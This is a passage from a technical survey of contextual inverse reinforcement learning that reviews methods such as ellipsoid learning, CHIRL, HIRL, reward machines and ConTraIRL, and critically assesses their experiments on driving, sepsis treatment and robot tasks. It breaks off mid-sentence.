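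Besbes and colleagues prove that, for a fixed data set, acting on the cost vector in the middle of those that still fit the data gives the best worst-case guarantee. Over a series of decisions, however, this strategy can do badly in every round without yielding any useful information. Their algorithm therefore encloses the candidate vectors in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and updates the cone only when the last decision was clearly suboptimal. Its total shortfall over $T$ decisions grows at most in proportion to $n^4 \ln T$, where $n$ is the number of unknown weights, while the best earlier guarantee grew with $\sqrt{T}$. The factor $n^4$ makes the bound weak for large problems, and the proof assumes that the expert never makes a mistake.

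### Tests where the true reward is known

In Belogolovsky and colleagues' driving simulator, a car overtakes slower traffic on a three-lane highway and can leave the road. The simulator has 1,531 states and three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The context is a blend of three sets of priorities. The researchers chose the true matrix, which maps context to reward weights, to produce varied behaviour rather than sensible driving. In one version, a row of the matrix gives avoiding collisions a weight of −1.

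On 80 contexts absent from training, all the methods eventually earned about as much true reward as the expert, averaged over five training sequences. Subgradient descent and evolution strategies needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method, contrary to the theoretical ranking. This was probably because they could reuse old demonstrations, while the ellipsoid method used each one once. In a separate comparison without reuse, exponential weights learned faster than subgradient descent, as the theory predicts.

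The researchers built the second simulator from 5,366 hospital records to model the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The context consists of measurements that stay fixed during treatment, such as age, and the state summarises those that change, such as blood pressure. The actions are doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers ran the ellipsoid algorithm on the recorded treatments to get a plausible true reward, then used the resulting matrix to generate expert behaviour.

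On 300 test contexts, policies derived from the learned reward earned nearly as much true reward as the expert. Learning from single 40-step trajectories instead of exact feature totals reduced true reward by less than half a percent. The learned policies often chose different actions from the expert, which can happen when several actions are about equally good.

The main baseline was behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state and the context without learning a reward. It matched the expert almost perfectly in training contexts but did poorly in unseen ones until it had far more data. Belogolovsky and colleagues point out that a small change in context changes the reward only slightly but can change which action is best, so a policy is harder to interpolate than a reward. The comparison somewhat favours reward learning, because that method planned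 with the simulator's true dynamics while the cloning network received a compressed description of them.

The true mapping was linear in the driving tests and the first sepsis tests, as the method assumes, so these results show that the method can find $W$ when such a mapping exists.

### When the weights jump

Linear weights are inaccurate when preferences change at a threshold. If the ambulance service treats every trip that is at least half urgent as an emergency, the true weight on an off-road stretch is −1 for those trips and −5 for the rest. A linear learner trained on the two extremes still assigns a weight of −3 for a half-urgent trip. It therefore rejects a shortcut that saves two minutes, scoring it 2 − 3 = −1 when the true score is 2 − 1 = +1. Just below the threshold, it accepts a shortcut that saves four minutes, scoring it about +1 when the true score is 4 − 5 = −1.

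Demonstrations at every grade would not fix this. Even if the learner knew the true weight at each grade, the least-squares line would run from 0 in a full emergency to −6 on a routine transfer. It would be off by 2 just on either side of the threshold and would give off-road driving no penalty in a full emergency, where the two-context learner had the right weight.

A neural network can replace the matrix, taking the context as input and outputting the feature weights. The subgradient still indicates how the weights should change, and backpropagation converts this into changes to the network's parameters. However, the loss is no longer convex, so training is not guaranteed to reach its lowest value. Belogolovsky and colleagues tested this version in the sepsis simulator with a true reward that switches between two sets of weights when the patient's age passes a threshold. After training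 on a small number of contexts, the network generalised to unseen patients about as well as the linear version had on the linear problem.

The patients in its training data fell on both sides of the threshold. A network trained only on the two extremes of the ambulance example would have no evidence that there is a jump or where it lies.

### What real treatment records can show

For the final experiment, Belogolovsky and colleagues used the records of 14,591 real sepsis patients, each covering at least 40 hours in four-hour steps. They trained on 60% of the patients, used 20% to decide when to stop training and tested on the rest. The context consisted of seven facts about the patient:

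- gender, age and weight
- a coma score and a score for other illnesses
- whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start
- whether the patient had been readmitted.

The actions were five dose levels of vasopressors. The researchers grouped the changing measurements into 5,000 states and estimated the dynamics separately for each of five clusters of patients.

The true reward behind the doctors' decisions is unknown, so the researchers could only measure how often each learned policy chose the same dose level as the doctor. The policy that used a neural network to map context to weights agreed with the doctors 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for behavioural cloning and 45.2% for the linear mapping.

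The low figure for the linear mapping is strong evidence that it was inadequate here, at least with these features, but the comparison doesn't show why. The linear mapping has 35,035 weights, while the network's layers imply roughly 350 million, so the network could capture thresholds, interactions between the seven facts and much else. The network was also about a hundred times larger than the cloning network, so it is hard to attribute the ten-point gap between them to learning a reward.

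Belogolovsky and colleagues offer only indirect evidence for their conclusion that doctors adapt treatment to the patient's context, though it may well be true. The linear mapping and the cloning network also received the context, so neither comparison isolates its effect. To show that effect, the researchers cite two methods from an earlier paper on similar data, which reached 80% and 79%. A direct test would train the same network without the seven facts.

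Agreement with doctors is also weak evidence that the learned reward is right. In the simulator, policies could earn nearly all the true reward with fairly low agreement, so a disagreement need not be a mistake. A policy that copies the doctors' habits would score well on agreement even if some of those habits harmed patients. The score also depends on how common each dose is. If 70% of the recorded doses fell into one level, a policy that always chose that level would score 70%.

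### The cost of planning for every context

Each subgradient requires solving a planning problem. Training with the neural network in the sepsis simulator ran for 200 steps with 32 contexts each, or 6,400 planning problems. Evolution strategies requires much more computation. In one driving experiment, it evaluated the loss for 250 random changes to $W$ at each of 50 steps, and each of these 12,500 evaluations required planning in all the contexts demonstrated so far.

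Putting the context into the state and running ordinary IRL requires more computation, because each planning problem then covers every context at once. A 12-state grid with 100 contexts becomes a 1,200-state problem. On such a grid, Belogolovsky and colleagues found that ordinary IRL's running time rose with the number of contexts, while their method's running time stayed the same.

After training, the learner can avoid some planning by reusing old policies. If the dynamics are the same in all contexts, an old policy collects the same feature totals from each state in a new context. Multiplying these totals by the new context's weights gives the policy's value in that context without planning. In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. This technique, generalised policy improvement, matched full planning in the sepsis simulator once there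 were enough training contexts.

Tanskanen, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Policies Enable Efficient and Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Populations*, move the computationally demanding step, reinforcement learning, to the start. They want to test video games with artificial players whose tastes vary as real players' do, so each player is a context. Ordinary IRL has to solve a separate reinforcement learning problem for each player. With 1,000 players and 50 reward guesses for each, it needs 50,000 rounds of training, or at least retraining.

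One method first trains a single policy that takes the reward's parameters as an additional input, so that it covers a family of rewards. It then reuses this policy to infer each player's reward, so checking another guess only requires giving the policy different reward parameters. In a navigation task and the battle game Derk, the method recovered the distinct preferences of a simulated population. It also took substantially less time than adversarial IRL, in which a reward model learns to tell expert behaviour from the agent's while the agent trains against it.

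A single policy that takes reward weights as input could also speed up learning $W$, since $c^\top W$ supplies those weights, provided the dynamics don't depend on the context. But any flaw in the policy would carry over into the inferred rewards. For instance, if the policy plays badly when given an unusually cautious player's weights, the algorithm may infer the wrong weights from that player's behaviour. The player's reward also has to belong to the family of reward functions chosen at the start.

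### What smoothness permits

If similar contexts have similar rewards, a policy made for one context should do reasonably well in a neighbouring one. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove this for the linear mapping. When the dynamics are the same everywhere, generalised policy improvement with stored contexts $c_1, \dots, c_N$ falls short of the best policy for a new context $c$ by at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j \lVert c - c_j \rVert_\infty,$$

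where $\phi_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward in any one step and the last factor is the largest difference between any entry of $c$ and the same entry of the nearest stored context. In the ambulance example, a halfway trip differs by 0.5 from both extremes. The bound is then $\phi_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least as much as any policy could earn, so it is useless. Storing a policy for every tenth of the urgency scale reduces the largest difference to 0.05 and the bound to a tenth of its size. The bound concerns the loss from not planning afresh. Errors in the learned $W$ come on top.

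Chapman and colleagues use the rates at which rewards and dynamics change with the context to create extra training data for an agent in a single context. Whenever it moves from a state $s$ to $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the algorithm also computes what would roughly have happened in a context that differs by $\Delta c$:

$$\bar{s}' = s' + \partial_c f\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \partial_c R\,\Delta c + \partial_{s'}R\;\partial_c f\,\Delta c.$$

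Here $f$ gives the next state, and the last term accounts for the change in reward from ending up in a slightly different state. The agent trains on these computed transitions as if it had visited the other context.

Suppose a robot earns $-(v-c)^2$ for running at speed $v$ when the target is $c$. In training, the target is 1.0 and the robot runs at 1.2, so its reward is −0.04 and changes with the target at a rate of $2(v-c) = 0.4$. Extrapolating linearly to a target of 1.1 gives an estimate of −0.04 + 0.04 = 0, while the true reward is −0.01. For a target of 1.5, the estimate is 0.16 and the true reward is −0.09. The second target is five times as far from the training target as the first, and its error is 25 times as large (0.25 versus 0.01), so the error grows with squared distance, as in their guarantee.

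Chapman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a cheetah with a target speed and an ant with a target direction, training ten policies for each comparison. In most contexts, the method did better than ordinary training in a single context and about as well as training in real neighbouring contexts, which needs data that their method doesn't. But for target speeds above 2.6, ordinary training worked best.

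No such method can predict a threshold that lies beyond the observed contexts. In the version of the ambulance example with a jump, the weights are constant near the emergency end of the scale, so extrapolating from there gives an off-road stretch on a routine transfer a weight of −1, when the true weight is −5.

All of these experiments assume that the reward is known. At every step, the agent in Chapman and colleagues' method observes both the reward and the rate at which it changes with the context. A learner that has only demonstrations must infer both, and demonstrations from one context do not reveal the rate unless the designer adds assumptions. With more contexts the learner can estimate the rate, but any error in that estimate produces an error in the reward that grows in proportion to the distance from the training context. In the robot example, a rate that is off by 0.1 adds an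 error of 0.01 at a target of 1.1, as much as the approximation itself adds. Closer to the training context, the error from the rate is the larger of the two, so the squared-distance guarantee does not hold for a reward learned from demonstrations.

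## Arranging contexts in a hierarchy of reward modules

A linear mapping can handle the traffic rule and the driver's intention if each possible value has an entry of 0 or 1 in the context, but each value then adds fixed amounts to the weights. "Turn right" therefore has the same effect whether the rule is keep left or keep right. Gao and colleagues' Context-Hierarchy IRL (CHIRL) lets one part of the context change the effect of another while still sharing what it learns between contexts. It builds the reward from small neural networks, called modules, and feeds the output of one into the next.

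The designer first arranges the context variables in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of nodes and arrows in which no route along the arrows returns to its start. At the junction, the traffic rule sits at the root and the intention below it. Each variable has a module, and the variable's current value selects the parameters that the module uses. The modules along the path from root to leaf make up the reward:

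$$R(s,c) = f_n\Big(\cdots f_2\big(f_1(s;\,\theta_1^{c_1});\,\theta_2^{c_2}\big)\cdots;\,\theta_n^{c_n}\Big).$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of the $i$-th variable on the path, $f_i$ is that variable's module and $\theta_i^{c_i}$ are the parameters for that value. For a right turn in Britain the formula becomes

$$R = f_2\big(f_1(s;\,\theta^{\text{keep left}});\,\theta^{\text{turn right}}\big).$$

The keep-left parameters might give every cell in a right-hand lane a score of −10 and pass this score on with the cell's position. The turn-right parameters might then add 1 at the right-hand exit. With this split, the learner would need to learn the lane penalty only once for each traffic rule, whatever the driver's intention. The designer can hope for this split, but the formula doesn't enforce it.

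### Training the modules

CHIRL looks for the parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable under a maximum-entropy model. The model gives action $a$ in state $s$ the log-probability

$$\log P(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the current state plus the discounted average of $V$ over the next states. If two actions have $Q$ values of 2 and 0, then $V$ is about 2.13 and the better action has a probability of 0.88.

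The loss $L$ is the negative log-probability of all the demonstrated actions. As in other maximum-entropy IRL, its gradient is the difference between expected visits, $\mu^R$, and demonstrated visits, $\mu^D$. The chain rule carries that difference into the modules:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{c}\sum_{s}\left[\mu^R_c(s) - \mu^D_c(s)\right]\frac{\partial R(s,c)}{\partial \theta}.$$

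Training proceeds as follows.

1. Split the demonstrations by context label.
2. For each context, select the parameters along its path through the graph and compute the reward of every state.
3. Find the maximum-entropy policy for that reward by value iteration, which updates $V$ repeatedly until it settles.
4. Compute how often this policy would visit each state from the demonstrated starting points.
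5. Subtract the demonstrated visits.
6. Send the difference back through the modules on the path and adjust their parameters.

Gao and colleagues repeated this for 500 passes in every test. The results depended heavily on how strongly they penalized large parameters, so they searched for the best settings for each method separately.

Suppose the current policy for a right turn under the keep-left rule enters a right-hand-lane cell on half its trips, while the demonstrators enter it on a tenth of theirs. Training lowers the cell's reward in response to this difference of 0.4. The correction changes the keep-left and turn-right parameters but not those for keep right, straight ahead or turn left. When training next covers left turns under the keep-left rule, it starts from the corrected keep-left parameters.

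The modules share data across contexts, so sixty demonstrations spread evenly over the six contexts give CHIRL thirty for each traffic rule and twenty for each intention. With a separate reward for each context, there would be ten for each reward.

### Counting the parameters

For the junction, CHIRL needs five sets of parameters, two for the rule and three for the intention, while separate rewards need six. Counting sets slightly understates the saving, because each separate reward needs a whole network and each of CHIRL's five sets covers only one module. The gap widens as the designer adds variables. If the designer also distinguishes wet from dry roads and day from night, CHIRL needs nine sets and separate rewards need 24.

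Gao and colleagues give a larger example, in which CHIRL needs 1,250 sets of parameters and separate rewards need 120,000. Their printed formula for the smaller number gives 1,230, a negligible difference that is probably due to a misprint. The formula gives 1,250 if $|A|+|C|$ is replaced with $|A|+|B|$, where the bars denote the number of values a variable has.

With one set of parameters per value of each variable, as at the junction, the example would need only 80 sets, but the total is above 1,200. The difference matters because it suggests that some modules in the example have separate parameters for each combination of values. If the intention module at the junction had separate parameters for each traffic rule, there would be 2 + 6 = 8 sets, more than the six separate rewards. Each of the six intention sets would be trained on only ten demonstrations. If the training data lacked right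 turns under keep left, the parameters for that combination would never be trained.

By any of these counts, the hierarchy needs at most about one set for every hundred contexts. But the example doesn't show whether the modules for a new combination would already exist after training. The tests all use far fewer than 120,000 contexts, so the count isn't evidence that the method works at that scale either.

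### What the baselines learn

Gao and colleagues compare CHIRL with three other methods, all of which received the context labels. MaxEnt is the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. DeepIRL is the undivided network, with the context as an extra input. The version of HIRL they tested uses the label to select one of several reward functions and learns each almost independently.

The original hierarchical IRL (HIRL) works without labels. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, designed it for tasks with several stages. In one of their grids, an agent has to visit square 0 and then square 1, passing through the same narrow gap on the way. The right move in the gap depends on whether the agent has already visited square 0, which its position doesn't reveal. The stage of the task is therefore a context, but unlike a traffic rule, it's one the agent can change by its own actions.

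HIRL finds the stages from the way the demonstrator moves. Within a stage, it assumes, each position is roughly a linear function of the one before. A switch from one linear function to another marks a possible boundary, and boundaries that recur in similar places across demonstrations become sub-goals. The algorithm then adds a flag to the state for each sub-goal, which changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches the sub-goal in the right order. A few flags replace the full history of the trip. Finally, HIRL runs maximum-entropy IRL with the reward

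$$R(s,a,v) = \theta_f^\top f(s,a) + \theta_s^\top v,$$

where $f$ is the list of ordinary features, $v$ the list of flags and $\theta_f$ and $\theta_s$ their weights. In this formula the ordinary features keep the same weights at every stage, so the original shares more between contexts than the version in the CHIRL comparison.

In a parallel-parking simulation with noisy steering, Krishnan and colleagues gave HIRL five demonstrations. It found two intermediate goals: getting into position and turning to the right angle before reversing. Agents trained on its reward reached an 80% success rate in 32% fewer steps than agents trained on one from ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. When the researchers hid the car's speed, only agents trained on the HIRL reward reached that success rate, probably because the flags made up for some of the missing information.

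Segmenting a task can also slow learning. In a maze with only one route to the exit, ordinary IRL already reveals the whole route, and training on HIRL's reward took 60% longer. HIRL also wouldn't reveal a traffic rule, because it finds boundaries from changes in motion. If a car drives on the left all day, nothing in its motion shows that a different rule applies elsewhere.

### Tests with a known reward

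Gao and colleagues used expected value difference to score the methods on three simulated tasks. In goal navigation, an agent crosses a small grid to a destination that depends on the context. CHIRL did better than MaxEnt and DeepIRL, but showed no clear advantage over HIRL. This is to be expected, since a single-level hierarchy leaves little to share between contexts.

At the junction, which has two levels, CHIRL began to outperform HIRL. The reward CHIRL learned closely matched the true one. MaxEnt did poorly, and DeepIRL, which confused turns, also did worse than CHIRL.

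The taxi task has ten contexts and the most complex hierarchy. The taxi moves on a 5-by-5 grid and takes a passenger from one of four terminals to another. The reward is -1 for each action, -10 for trying to pick up or set down the passenger in the wrong place, and 20 for a delivery. The graph divides the task into fetching the passenger (Get), delivering the passenger (Put) and driving to a given terminal (Nav). Get and Put both use Nav, so Nav has to be learned only once.

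Within Get, the learner treats "drive to terminal R" as a single action that ends at R. It trains Nav separately to do the driving, using the parts of the demonstrations where the taxi is heading to a terminal. When the finished policy chooses to drive to R, it calls Nav like a subroutine, and Nav returns control when the taxi arrives.

The graph also specifies which facts each subtask can ignore. A full state consists of the taxi's position (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (5, counting the taxi itself) and the destination (4), so there are 500 states.

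| Subtask | Information needed | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Get | Taxi position, passenger location | 125 |
| Put | Taxi position, destination | 100 |
| Nav | Taxi position | 25 |

Gao and colleagues separated the two benefits by training a version of CHIRL that kept the modules but planned over all 500 states. With at least 64 demonstrations, both versions learned good rewards, but the original, which planned over smaller state spaces, trained faster. HIRL needed more demonstrations and took much longer to train. The modules therefore mainly reduce the data required, and ignoring irrelevant facts mainly reduces computation.

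The saving in computation increases with the size of the grid. On a 20-by-20 grid the full task has 8,000 states, while Nav has 400. CHIRL's training time rose slowly as the grid grew, and its lead over HIRL widened. DeepIRL failed to find a suitable reward on the larger grid.

These savings depend on the designer being right about what is irrelevant. Suppose a driver prefers to collect passengers whose destinations are nearby. The destination then matters during Get, and a learner that ignores it can't represent this preference, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

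### Driving from images

The fourth test uses CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, with demonstrations from several simulated towns. The network receives a 256-by-256-pixel overhead view of the car's surroundings and outputs a cost for each cell of a 64-by-64 grid. The context combines the side of the road with one of four manoeuvres: turning left, turning right, going straight or following the lane. Gao and colleagues argue that the grid can move with the car because driving consists of local skills that recur from place to place.

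The true reward is unknown here, so the researchers measured how closely the planned paths followed the demonstrated ones. They used modified Hausdorff distance, which averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other. The average is computed in both directions, and the larger one is reported. They also computed the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Lower is better on both measures.

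| Method | Distance, full routes | Distance, intersections | Negative log-likelihood, full routes | Negative log-likelihood, intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIRL | 0.713 m | 2.248 m | 12.548 | 12.809 |
| HIRL | 0.542 m | 0.434 m | 12.332 | 11.998 |
| CHIRL | 0.440 m | 0.234 m | 12.115 | 11.808 |

The differences between CHIRL and HIRL are much larger than the variation between training runs. At intersections, however, CHIRL's error is 2.014 m smaller than DeepIRL's, and HIRL, which barely shares data, achieves 1.814 m of that reduction. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore comes from having separate parameters for each context, and the remaining tenth from sharing them. On full routes, the total improvement is smaller, and sharing accounts for more than a third of it. The intersection result is good evidence that a single undivided network did poorly on this task, but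 weaker evidence that the hierarchy helps.

The comparison also depends on reliable labels. Gao and colleagues count explicit context as an advantage because an operator can control which behaviour the car selects. They suggest adding traffic lights as another variable, so that a red light selects a module for stopping. Explicit labels also carry a risk, since a car that mistakes a red light for green will select the wrong module and drive on.

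### Composing a pair that never occurred

Suppose the training data cover every combination at the junction except a right turn under keep left. If each value has its own parameters, CHIRL can immediately compose a reward for the missing combination. A designer might hope this reward will be correct, since every part of it has been trained.

But a right turn crosses the path of oncoming cars only under keep left. Suppose the reward for turning in front of an oncoming car is −10 if the driver's route crosses that car's path and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the rule module outputs $r = 1$ under keep right and $r = -1$ under keep left, and that the intention module computes $a + br$, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each intention.

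| Intention | Reward under keep right | Reward under keep left | Parameters that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0 | $a = b = 0$ |
| Turn left | −10 | 0 | $a = b = -5$ |
| Turn right | 0 | Not observed | Any with $a + b = 0$ |

The reward for the missing pair is $a - b$. The parameters $a = -5$ and $b = 5$ fit the five training contexts perfectly, and so do $a = b = 0$, but the first setting gives the correct value of −10 and the second gives 0. A penalty on large parameters favours the zeros, so the car would turn across oncoming traffic as if the road were clear.

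More demonstrations of the five known pairs wouldn't help, because none of them feeds the output of the keep-left parameters into the turn-right parameters. A designer could help by describing turns as crossing or not crossing the oncoming lane, and by giving the yielding penalty a branch of the graph that bypasses the traffic rule. The penalty learned from left turns under keep right would then apply to right turns under keep left. The transfer would come from the designer's knowledge of traffic, which the modules only make easy to express.

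Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, make the related point that a modular design guarantees that modules can be combined, but not that each module will specialise in the part of the task its designer intended. Similar problems can arise in undivided networks. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) identifies the weights a trained network needs for a particular function by freezing all the weights and learning which ones can be switched off. It reports that networks learned separate weights for certain combinations of commands, even when the same rules governed the other combinations. A turn-right module trained only under keep right could likewise specialise in right turns under keep right, rather than right turns in general.

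Gao and colleagues report no test on a context withheld from training. The learned rewards they display for CARLA include every pairing of traffic rule and manoeuvre. Their results therefore show that the modules use data from known contexts efficiently, but their ability to handle new combinations remains a conjecture. Their junction simulation could be used to test it directly, by training on five contexts and measuring expected value difference on the sixth. This would be an easy test, though, because the true reward in that simulation covers lanes, the divider and getting through the junction, but not yielding to other cars.

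### Learning the graph instead of supplying it

CHIRL needs a designer to supply the graph and to label every step of every demonstration. Its planning is also tabular, meaning it computes a value for each state in a finite list. Even in CARLA, where the input is an image, it plans over 4,096 grid cells. Gao and colleagues name continuous state spaces as future work.

Several researchers have since learned graphs from behaviour, mostly in the form of reward machines. The nodes of a reward machine record progress through a task, and its arrows show which event leads from one node to another. The reward depends on the current node and the latest event. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) search for the most probable reward machine given an expert's demonstrations.

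Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer the graph by identifying pairs of histories that cannot share a node. In one example, a robot patrols four rooms in the order A, B, C, D. If it behaves differently in the same cell after visiting A than after visiting A and B, the two histories must lead to different nodes. The algorithm collects all such pairs and searches for the smallest machine that assigns the histories in each pair to different nodes. Ordinary IRL then learns the rewards.

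The method provably finds a machine with the same optimal behaviour as the true one if it is given the expert's policy for all histories of up to $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $u_{\max}$ is the largest number of nodes the machine might have. For the patrol, with 16 cells and four nodes, that is 256 steps, though six were enough in practice.

Behaviour doesn't always reveal the graph, however. In a block-stacking task, Shehab and colleagues gave the robot 1 point at every step after it completed the stack properly. If the robot passed through a forbidden arrangement, it earned 0.2 points once and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so the optimal policy was to act at random and its behaviour looked the same in both cases. More than a thousand four-node machines fitted the data, and the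 smallest machine that fitted had only three nodes.

This method still needs labels that say, for instance, which cells belong to room A. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, learns the labels along with the machine. In a 16-cell warehouse, its algorithm used the expert's policy for histories of up to nine steps to identify the pick-up point, the drop-off point and the danger zone, though not their names. Comparing all histories quickly becomes impractical, and in the patrol task it produced 414 million contradictory pairs, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Asking only about pairs on which the remaining candidate machines were most evenly split reduced this to 0.15 gigabytes, and the algorithm still found the correct machine in 29 of 30 trials. The paper presents the work as a foundation rather than a practical system, since it assumes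 a finite list of states and exact knowledge of the expert's policy.

None of these methods learns the kind of graph that CHIRL uses. The nodes of a reward machine are stages that follow one another, while CHIRL's graph shows how variables such as traffic rule and intention combine. Work on related problems doesn't provide a way to learn such a graph either. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning which sub-goals lead to others, but the agent already has a reward and learns by trial and error. Methods that extract hierarchies of skills from demonstrations often need additional input. According to *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), one of them, OMPN, requires action labels, a known order of skills and a preset number of levels.

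For continuous control, *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) replaces the supplied labels with variables that the learner infers. One variable represents the task and stays fixed for an episode, and another represents the current skill and can change at every step. Training rewards the learner when the task variable can be recovered from its behaviour. On simulated robots, the method did better than earlier imitation methods for multiple tasks, although the demonstrations contained only states and actions. But the two levels are built into the method, and the learner chooses its own codes for the tasks. To get a right turn under keep left, a user would have to find a code that produces one, and after training on the other five pairs there may be no such code.

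## Splitting context into factors and recombining them

A legged hospital robot can reach the next floor by a ramp or by the stairs. The context has two parts, whether the floor is dry or wet and whether the robot is carrying an empty tray or a bowl of soup. The table gives the reward for taking the ramp, and the reward for taking the stairs is fixed at 0.

| | Empty tray | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 2 | 5 |
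| Wet floor | 3 | ? |

Soup raises the ramp's reward by 3, because it spills on the stairs. A wet floor raises it by 1, because wet stairs are slippery. If these effects add, the missing cell is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. But suppose that a robot carrying soup tends to slide on a wet ramp, and the true value is only 1. In general,

$$r(d,g) = m + u(d) + v(g) + w(d,g),$$

where $m$ is the starting value of 2, $u$ and $v$ are the separate effects of the floor and the load, and $w$ is their interaction. Here the interaction in the missing cell is −5, so the additive prediction is too high by 5. As with the missing right turn at the junction, the known cells fit perfectly either way, so training can't reveal the error.

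A more flexible model has the same limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which make predictions from a new case's similarity to the training cases and approximate some neural networks. They assumed that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many parts they share. With two parts, such a model can learn any interaction in the pairings it has seen, but its prediction for an unseen pairing can only be a sum of one value per part. With three parts, it can also reuse what it learned about a pair of parts it has seen together. If the robot had carried soup over wet floors by day, the model could use what it learned about that pair at night.

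The model may also get the additive part wrong. Suppose two cases gain a similarity of 1 for each part they share. A kernel model then predicts 6 for the missing cell. Now let the model also recognise exact pairings, which raises each case's similarity to itself from 2 to 3. It still fits the three known cells, but its prediction drops to 2.9, because it credits part of each reward to the particular pairing and loses that part when the pairing is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak, and they found that their theory also captured the behaviour of several kinds of deep image networks. (In the hospital example, 2.9 happens to be closer to the truth than 6, but only by luck.)

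A designer can sometimes avoid the interaction by basing the reward on something else. If the robot is penalized for spilling soup instead of rewarded for choosing the ramp, the reward needs no term for soup on wet floors. A policy trained on wet floors will learn that the ramp leads to spills. Whether rewards add therefore depends on which states the reward describes and on whether the agent can train under the new dynamics.

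### Two encoders and a sum of similarities

Gui, Banerjee and Doshi (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, build a reward that adds in this way. A context is a pair $(d,g)$ of dynamics and goal. A target pairing $(d^*,g^*)$ is supported if the source contexts, those with full demonstrations, include each part but never both together:

$$p(d^*) > 0, \qquad p(g^*) > 0, \qquad p(d^*,g^*) = 0.$$

In the hospital example, ConTraIRL supports soup on a wet floor, but not a goal that the robot has never had. The graph-based modules of the previous section also reuse known parts, but one module transforms the output of another, whereas ConTraIRL keeps the parts separate until the last step.

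For each source context, the learner receives labels for the dynamics and the goal, and one complete expert trajectory that contains states but no actions. Two neural networks, called encoders, turn each state into short lists of numbers, called codes. The dynamics encoder $\Phi_d(s,d)$ outputs four numbers and the goal encoder $\Phi_g(s,g)$ outputs two.

A contrastive loss trains each encoder to ignore the factor that the other one encodes. For example, the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has to walk in a given direction on whichever legs still work. Two expert states with the same working legs, at the same stage of the movement, should get similar dynamics codes even if one robot is heading forwards and the other left. States with different working legs, or at different stages, should get dissimilar codes. To do both, the dynamics encoder has to discard the direction. Similarly, the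 goal encoder has to discard which legs work.

The stages come from phase labels. Before training, the designer writes rules that sort every state into one of 20 stages, using quantities such as joint positions, speeds and elapsed time. The rules may differ between sets of working legs, so that a stage means the same thing for an Ant with one good leg as for an Ant with three. Writing these rules by hand takes a lot of knowledge, and would be hard for behaviour with no clear progression. Gui and colleagues list the need for comparable phase labels as a main limitation.

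The reward is the sum of two similarities:

$$R(s,d,g,\psi) = \Phi_d(s,d)^\top \bar z_d(\psi) + \Phi_g(s,g)^\top \bar z_g(\psi).$$

Here $\psi$ is the stage, $\bar z_d(\psi)$ is the average code of expert states with dynamics $d$ at that stage, and $\bar z_g(\psi)$ is the average code of those with goal $g$. An Ant that uses its good legs well but walks in the wrong direction might score 0.9 on the first term and 0.2 on the second, for a reward of 1.1. The formula has no term for the interaction between $d$ and $g$, so an interaction can affect behaviour only through the states the agent reaches.

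A further loss teaches the encoders to tell the expert from the learner. For the dynamics encoder, with one learner state per comparison, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{(b-a)/\tau}\right)\right],$$

where $a$ is the similarity between the codes of two expert states, $b$ is the similarity between an expert state and a learner state, and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.07. All the states compared share the same dynamics and stage. If the learner's states look just like the expert's, the loss is 0.69. If the two expert states are more alike by 0.3, it is 0.014. The encoders reduce the loss by finding whatever still separates the expert from the learner, and the policy then earns reward by removing that difference.

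Training repeats three steps.

1. Update both encoders.
2. Recompute the average expert codes for every factor and stage.
3. Train a policy in each context on the new reward.

The target pairings are among these contexts, so the agent practises in them while the reward is still changing. The learner also receives some expert states from each target pairing, called anchors, which are normally a random 20% of the states in a single trajectory. A pairing introduced after training would need its own anchors and presumably more training. One training run on a single workstation took from 8 hours for the simplest robot to 26 hours for the Ant.

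### What the matching theorem covers

Gui and colleagues prove that their reward measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's. A policy's occupancy $\rho$ is the distribution of the states it visits. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states. Write $D^d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ for the distance between $\rho_E(\cdot \mid d,\psi)$ and $\rho_\pi(\cdot \mid d,\psi)$, the occupancies of the expert and the policy given the dynamics and the stage, and $D^g_{\mathrm{TV}}$ for the distance given the goal and the stage. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the largest gap in average reward between expert and policy that any pair of encoders could produce, with codes of length at most one. Then

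$$\tfrac14\left(D^d_{\mathrm{TV}} + D^g_{\mathrm{TV}}\right) \;\le\; \mathcal{D} \;\le\; 2\left(D^d_{\mathrm{TV}} + D^g_{\mathrm{TV}}\right).$$

If the gap is 0.1, the two distances add up to at least 0.05 and at most 0.4. If training brings the gap to zero, both distances are zero:

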